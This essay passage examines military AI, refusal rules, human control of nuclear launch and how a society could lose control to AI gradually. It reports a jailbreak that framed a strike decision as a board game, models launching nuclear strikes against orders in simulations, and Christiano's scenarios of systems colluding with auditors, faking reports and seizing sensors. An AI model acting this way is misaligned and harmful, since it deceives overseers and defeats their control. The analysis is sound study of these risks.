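Some researchers want to build that refusal into AI systems. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse to break certain laws even when the people they work for tell them to. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) calls for similar limits on military AI, so that a head of state or a general could not use it to seize power.

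Machines could be better than soldiers at refusing orders in one respect. A government can replace a general who refuses, but if every drone ran the same software, all of them would refuse at once. For the same reason, anyone who removed the rule that makes them refuse would have a whole army that obeyed. Changing that rule should therefore require the consent of several bodies, such as a court and a legislature as well as the defence ministry.

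An operator might get around the rule without removing it, by misdescribing the situation. Several models refused when prompts asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game, and all nine models played. A soldier in a square can see that the "armed rebels" are students, but software that knows only what its operators tell it could faithfully enforce the law based on false information.

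Unlawful orders are also hard to recognise when the stakes are highest. If two politicians each claim to have won an election and order the army to arrest the other, the software must determine which one is president. Its designers could make it wait for a particular court to rule, but that would work only if neither politician had replaced the judges with loyalists.

A system that can disobey orders might also attack when told not to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a study of 12 models that sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes in simulations. Designers could allow a weapon to refuse an order to fire but never to fire without one. It might then wrongly hold back during a real attack, so an army would need crews who could take over. This restriction seems worthwhile in most cases, though less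 clearly so for missile defence.

### Rules and programmes in 2026

The 2023 version of the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. US policy does not require people to approve every shot or machines to refuse any order. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, and supervised defences such as Patriot are exempt from it. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the update that the president ordered in June does not need a vote in Congress.

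Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reports that President Donald Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 and promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history", according to Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'*. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, led by a four-star officer. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, adds that it would develop autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the services. The Pentagon wants to open it by October 2027 but needs Congress's approval. Congress could use that vote to demand, for example, evidence that crews can still take over from the machines.

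Earlier in the year, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI was too unreliable to run such weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

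The Pentagon had a reasonable point, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. Anthropic's point about reliability was also reasonable, and the war games support it. But a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard because the customer can switch to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its published terms bar the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so that limit could weaken if the department relaxed its policy.

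Governments have gone furthest in committing to human control over nuclear launch. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such commitment, all but Israel and North Korea. The American and Chinese statement is not a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to inspect the other's systems. It also covers only the final decision. The second version of Critch's flash war would comply with it, because people decide to retaliate, even though they act on false information from a machine.

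For other weapons, the first international rules have yet to be drafted. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed in Geneva on November 21 to start drafting some, after 13 years of discussion. They have not settled whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The drafters have two years and must also agree on a definition. If they take the full two years, they will finish about a year after the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to open.

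## How early one would have to act

How early a society must act depends on when it can no longer reverse course and how long it takes to notice a problem and fix it. A late start on rules for autonomous weapons, for example, does limited damage if people can still change course afterwards, but otherwise a late response may be no better than none.

### When it becomes too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that people should worry less about the day machines take charge than about the point of no return, the day when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly. In one of his examples, many weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can muster the political support to slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions. In another, persuasion software has made politics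 so tribal that no government will listen to a warning. In both examples, the point of no return comes while people still hold every office.

Kokotajlo's definition depends on whose influence counts. A few worried researchers could lose all their influence while voters and generals kept theirs. A wider definition, under which humans in general could no longer regain control without intolerable losses, might put the date years later. Kokotajlo also accepts that there may be no single day, because influence could decline over several years and may already be declining.

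*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and having no realistic means of regaining it. Heavy dependence on machines or a temporary loss of control is not enough.

Suppose a country lets AI run its electricity grid. The country is dependent but can still recover if its old control-room engineers could be back at work within a month. It may not be able to recover if they have all retired and the new equipment no longer accepts manual commands. This could happen while parliament was still in charge of everything else, so a country can lose its means of recovery before it loses its influence. A government that waited to act until it had lost both would, by definition, have waited too long.

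Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, grade losses of control by severity, meaning how many people they harm and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They distinguish three grades:

- A deviation does some harm but is easy to contain. One AI coding tool wiped a company's whole database after its user had told it to change nothing.
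- A bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to pull the systems offline.
- A strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

The line between the first two grades is about $1.4 billion in damage, which Stix and colleagues adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage. Eight of those were bounded and four ended in extinction.

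The grading works better for accidents than for gradual change. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for a scenario's persistence as for its severity, so their chart cannot show a loss that costs little at first but is very hard to reverse. The power grid could be such a case, since automating it might save money for years. They leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is too uncertain, though they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose starting point is hard to identify. Persistence matters more than severity for deciding when to act, because a country that recovers from a terrible blackout can still prevent the next one.

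### Counting back from year 10

Suppose the country's dependence on AI to run the grid will become irreversible in year 10. Training new engineers takes three years, so that work must begin by year 7. Passing a law that requires power companies to train them takes four years, so parliament must start by year 3. The statistics that would persuade parliament are two years old when they appear, so the figures it sees in year 3 describe year 1:

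10 − 3 − 4 − 2 = 1

The response must start in year 1, when hardly anybody would see a problem. If the share of the grid that nobody can run by hand doubles every two years and reaches 80% in year 10, it is only about 3.5% in year 1.

Preparing in advance moves the deadline:

| What the country has ready | Latest conditions it can respond to | Share of the grid nobody can run by hand |
|---|---|---|
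| Nothing | Year 1 | 3.5% |
| Reserve engineers, but no law | Year 4 | 10% |
| A law that takes effect automatically, but no engineers | Year 5 | 14% |
| Both | Year 8 | 40% |

A country with both could wait for much better evidence before it restricted anything. Four years is a realistic time for a law to take effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply later.

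The calculation assumes that the deadline is year 10, but nobody knows when it will be. If it were equally likely to fall anywhere between year 5 and year 15, an unprepared country that responded to conditions in year 1 would have only a 50% chance of meeting it. The calculation also assumes that the country's leaders agree to act as soon as they see the figures.

### The case for waiting

Davidson thinks society can leave most of this work until the problem starts to show. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that preparing for an AI takeover or a coup carried out with AI is urgent, because people might notice either one too late and powerful opponents would fight any response. If the loss of control were gradual, people could study it as it happened, understand it much better than anyone does today, and use far more capable AI to deal with it. They would also have a very strong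 reason to stop it if they were all about to lose everything.

He is probably right that many early rules would miss their target. A legislator who tried to regulate social media in 1995 would have been guessing. Effort is also limited, so working on a distant problem leaves less time for preventing a coup.

But understanding a problem helps only if people can still act on it. The country in the example might know far more about its grid in year 9 than in year 1 and still have no time to train anybody. Davidson's other source of help, better AI, depends on alignment, since a system subtly serving other ends could hardly be trusted to say so. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly machines, would not want them rolled back.

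A strong reason to act may not appear either. Arguing against his own view, Davidson imagined leaders who were in no danger of dying and whose ideologies led them to believe that nothing of value was being lost. Some of these leaders refused mutually beneficial deals because they thought the other side had done unforgivable things. He still considered this unlikely. He also told one of the 2025 paper's authors that people could watch the process in real time and respond, which is true only if the information they see is accurate.

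### When the measurements look good

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how those measurements could mislead. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes. Training a system to prevent crime is much harder, because somebody would have to know about unreported crimes. At first, reducing reported crime also reduces actual crime. Later, a police force run by software could lower the number of reports by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Investors could similarly see their wealth grow on paper while their advisers misled them about what that wealth was achieving.

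For a while, people notice problems with the measurements and correct them. Eventually the work becomes too complicated for them to check, and they hand the checking over to machines as well. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people are getting richer. Some states may slow the transition, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

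The second half of the essay describes systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well because doing so earns them more of it. They stop behaving well once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. That failure would probably happen during a war or some other crisis. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that frightens them into a larger response.

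He developed the first half of the essay in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which society is unusually careful:

1. Machines design and run factories, investments and weapons so complicated that people can judge them only by results.
2. Some results turn out to be false. An investment adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened.
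3. People fix these problems. They penalise a system when a fraud comes to light later, audit the auditors, and add so many cameras that corrupting one achieves nothing.
4. Drones begin to steal and kidnap. New rules make attacks traceable and the attacks stop, though nobody understands how the rules work.
5. Machines now build and maintain the cameras too. Some automated watchdogs always report that all is well, while more suspicious ones always report a danger they cannot explain, so people stop listening.
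6. The machines seize or destroy the sensors and feed themselves perfect reports. People are dead or powerless.

The last good moment to act in this story comes between the third and fourth steps. People still understand enough to shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. People are also moving into beautiful new homes, and the only evidence against the machines is that nobody can explain what the factories are doing. Visible harm doesn't appear until the sixth step, so a government that waited for it would act too late.

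Christiano deliberately made the story unlikely. He wrote that in it alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He thought a real society might well descend into open fraud and theft much earlier, which would at least be obvious. The world in the story also changes in about three years, and he considered the story much less frightening if change were slower. The story shows that years of successful repairs are poor evidence that the next repair will work, but it does not show that events will unfold this way.

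### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In his reading, every feedback loop in both makes matters worse. He would expect strikes, riots, new parties, political blocs for and against AI, and large differences between the United States, China and the European Union. Fear of advanced AI could change society enough to redirect the technology before it arrived, which he calls a "social singularity". Predicting that humans will lose control might therefore help prevent that outcome.

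American opinion gives Jedlička some support. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only about a tenth were more excited than concerned. Views differ elsewhere, as he would expect. International surveys have generally found more optimism about AI in much of Asia than in Europe and North America.

An opinion costs nothing, however, and someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may use it all day. Past attempts to stop a profitable technology are better evidence of what people will actually do, and the results are mixed:

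- English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed.
- English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. Jedlička describes the direct effects of such revolts as often short-lived, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that these machines did not return on the old scale.
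- Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. In 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected it, and it never opened.
- Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. It decided the next year to close its remaining plants, and the last ones shut in 2023.
- American health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s. The United States began phasing it out in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021.

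Austria could abandon the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in a day because it did not yet depend on it. Germany needed 12 years to phase out nuclear power, even though it could buy electricity from its neighbours and burn coal in the meantime. Leaded petrol lasted for decades, although a country that gave it up gave its rivals very little advantage. Fossil fuels are harder to give up, and Jedlička uses them as an example of a danger that people may recognise only after they have become deeply dependent. AI that runs factories and armies seems closer to fossil fuels than to Zwentendorf, because a country that gives it up may become poorer and weaker than one that does not. These five hand-picked cases suggest, but can't prove, that resistance works better before a society depends on the technology.

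The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which Jedlička cites, illustrates why one would have to act early. Writers stopped work for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. They could do this because the studios still needed their scripts. If the studios had already been able to make every show without writers, the strike would have put no pressure on them.

Jedlička is therefore right that a smooth decline is far from certain, and anyone who assigns a high probability to disaster should account for backlash. But his objection doesn't show that people can safely wait, because the resistance he expects also has to happen in time. He acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the system it opposes, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest begins. He does not estimate how likely a successful reversal would be.

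### What could serve as a trigger

To respond in time, a government would have to choose in advance what it would respond to. Powerful AI should speed up economic growth, but Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that this could easily happen too late to serve as a warning. Transforming an economy means building factories and making AI cheaper than workers, whereas a single system that cost a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction. European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on that comparison, and he accepts that growth could also speed up years before the point of no return.

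Four other measures come closer to what matters:

| Possible trigger | What it measures | How it could mislead | Who tracks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of income | Whether people still command what the economy produces | Owners may sign whatever an AI proposes, and a fall in labour's share may only mean that other people own more | Statistical agencies publish labour's share, but not the share that AI controls |
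| Share of decisions nobody reviews | How far people still steer | Thousands of trivial decisions can hide an important one, and a rubber stamp counts as a review | A few companies, each in its own way |
| Success in shutdown drills | Whether people can stop a system | Managers may hold drills on quiet days, and an AI may behave differently in a drill | Banks and power companies rehearse failures, but there seems to be no public record for AI |
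| Ability to run essential services without AI | Whether people could bear to leave it off | Staff who pass this year may retire next year, and one service may rely on another that fails | Some regulators require backup plans, but there seems to be no national measure |

Kulveit and colleagues propose several versions of the first two. They would measure AI's share of national output as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. The separate category would help because, in ordinary statistics, the earnings of a machine-run firm would appear as a return to its owners even if they controlled nothing. Trivial cases also distort a measure of spending less than a count of decisions. If an AI makes 990 purchases of $10 without review and a manager reviews ten of $100,000, 99% of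 the decisions go unreviewed but only about 1% of the money does.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the most popular cultural content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. The legislation measure looks weak, because tax law was too complex for most citizens to understand long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds at which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open research question, so a government could use their indicators to see a trend but not yet to decide when to act.

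Sienicki and Sienicki propose a test with two parts, influence and the means of recovery. The first two triggers in the table measure influence, while drills and manual operation measure the means of recovery. Drills and manual operation deserve priority, because a country that can still recover has time to correct its other mistakes. They are also easier to test directly. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored it within hours, largely by sending crews to operate the substations by hand. Without manual switches and people who knew how to use them, recovery would have taken much longer.

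A government could require each essential service to run for a week every year without AI, on dates chosen by an inspector. A service that failed could not automate further until it passed. A week is long enough to reveal missing staff, though not everything that might go wrong in a month. Some drills would also have to cover several services at once, because a hospital that can manage without AI still needs electricity, and the engineers who restore the electricity need a working telephone network.

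Shutdown drills are hardest to run on the systems where they matter most. An army that switched off its missile defences for a week would invite an attack. It could test one battery at a time while the others provided cover, but it would learn little about whether it could switch them all off at once.

### The price of acting too soon

Early action can be wasteful, and some of the waste is permanent. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 4% a year, and a country delays it for five years. Its economy ends up about 9% smaller than it would have been, and the gap remains if the economy then grows at 4%. If AI would also have found a drug that saves 20,000 lives a year, and the delay postpones the drug by two years, 40,000 more people die.

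Germany's nuclear exit shows that precautions can cause harm that is easy to overlook. Campaigners wanted the plants closed to protect people from a nuclear accident. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures had caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly through air pollution from the extra coal that power companies burned.

Rules made too early can also target the wrong things. In 1865, Britain required a person to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and it did not free light vehicles from such restrictions until 1896. False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. Stix and colleagues want clearer definitions of loss of control partly to avoid such false alarms.

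Some early measures cost far less than others. Suppose reserve crews for essential services cost 0.1% of national output a year, which adds up to 1% of one year's output over a decade. For someone who considers a permanent loss of control as bad as losing ten years' output, the crews are worth paying for if they reduce the probability of losing control by more than 0.1 percentage points. The five-year delay would have to reduce it by about 27 points, because an economy that is 9% smaller for 30 years loses roughly 2.7 years' output.

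These figures depend mostly on how bad one thinks the loss would be. Someone who thought it as bad as losing 1,000 years' output would accept the delay for a reduction of about 0.27 points. Barnett, who doesn't think a peaceful loss of power is bad in itself, might reject even the crews unless they also protected people from violence or theft.

Kokotajlo favours a long delay. Lawfare describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, as a policy path to delaying superintelligence, which they consider necessary to keep the disruption from outweighing the benefits. Rivals would have to agree to such a delay, since a country that stopped alone could fall behind, like the states that slow down in Christiano's stories.

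Reserve crews and drills need no such agreement. A country that keeps its engineers in practice gives up a little efficiency, but it may gain an advantage in war, when an enemy will try to disable its AI. It could adopt these measures now and also pass a law that would restrict automation only if essential services fail their tests. The law should expire after a few years unless parliament renews it, so that a mistaken restriction does not last as long as the red flag laws did.
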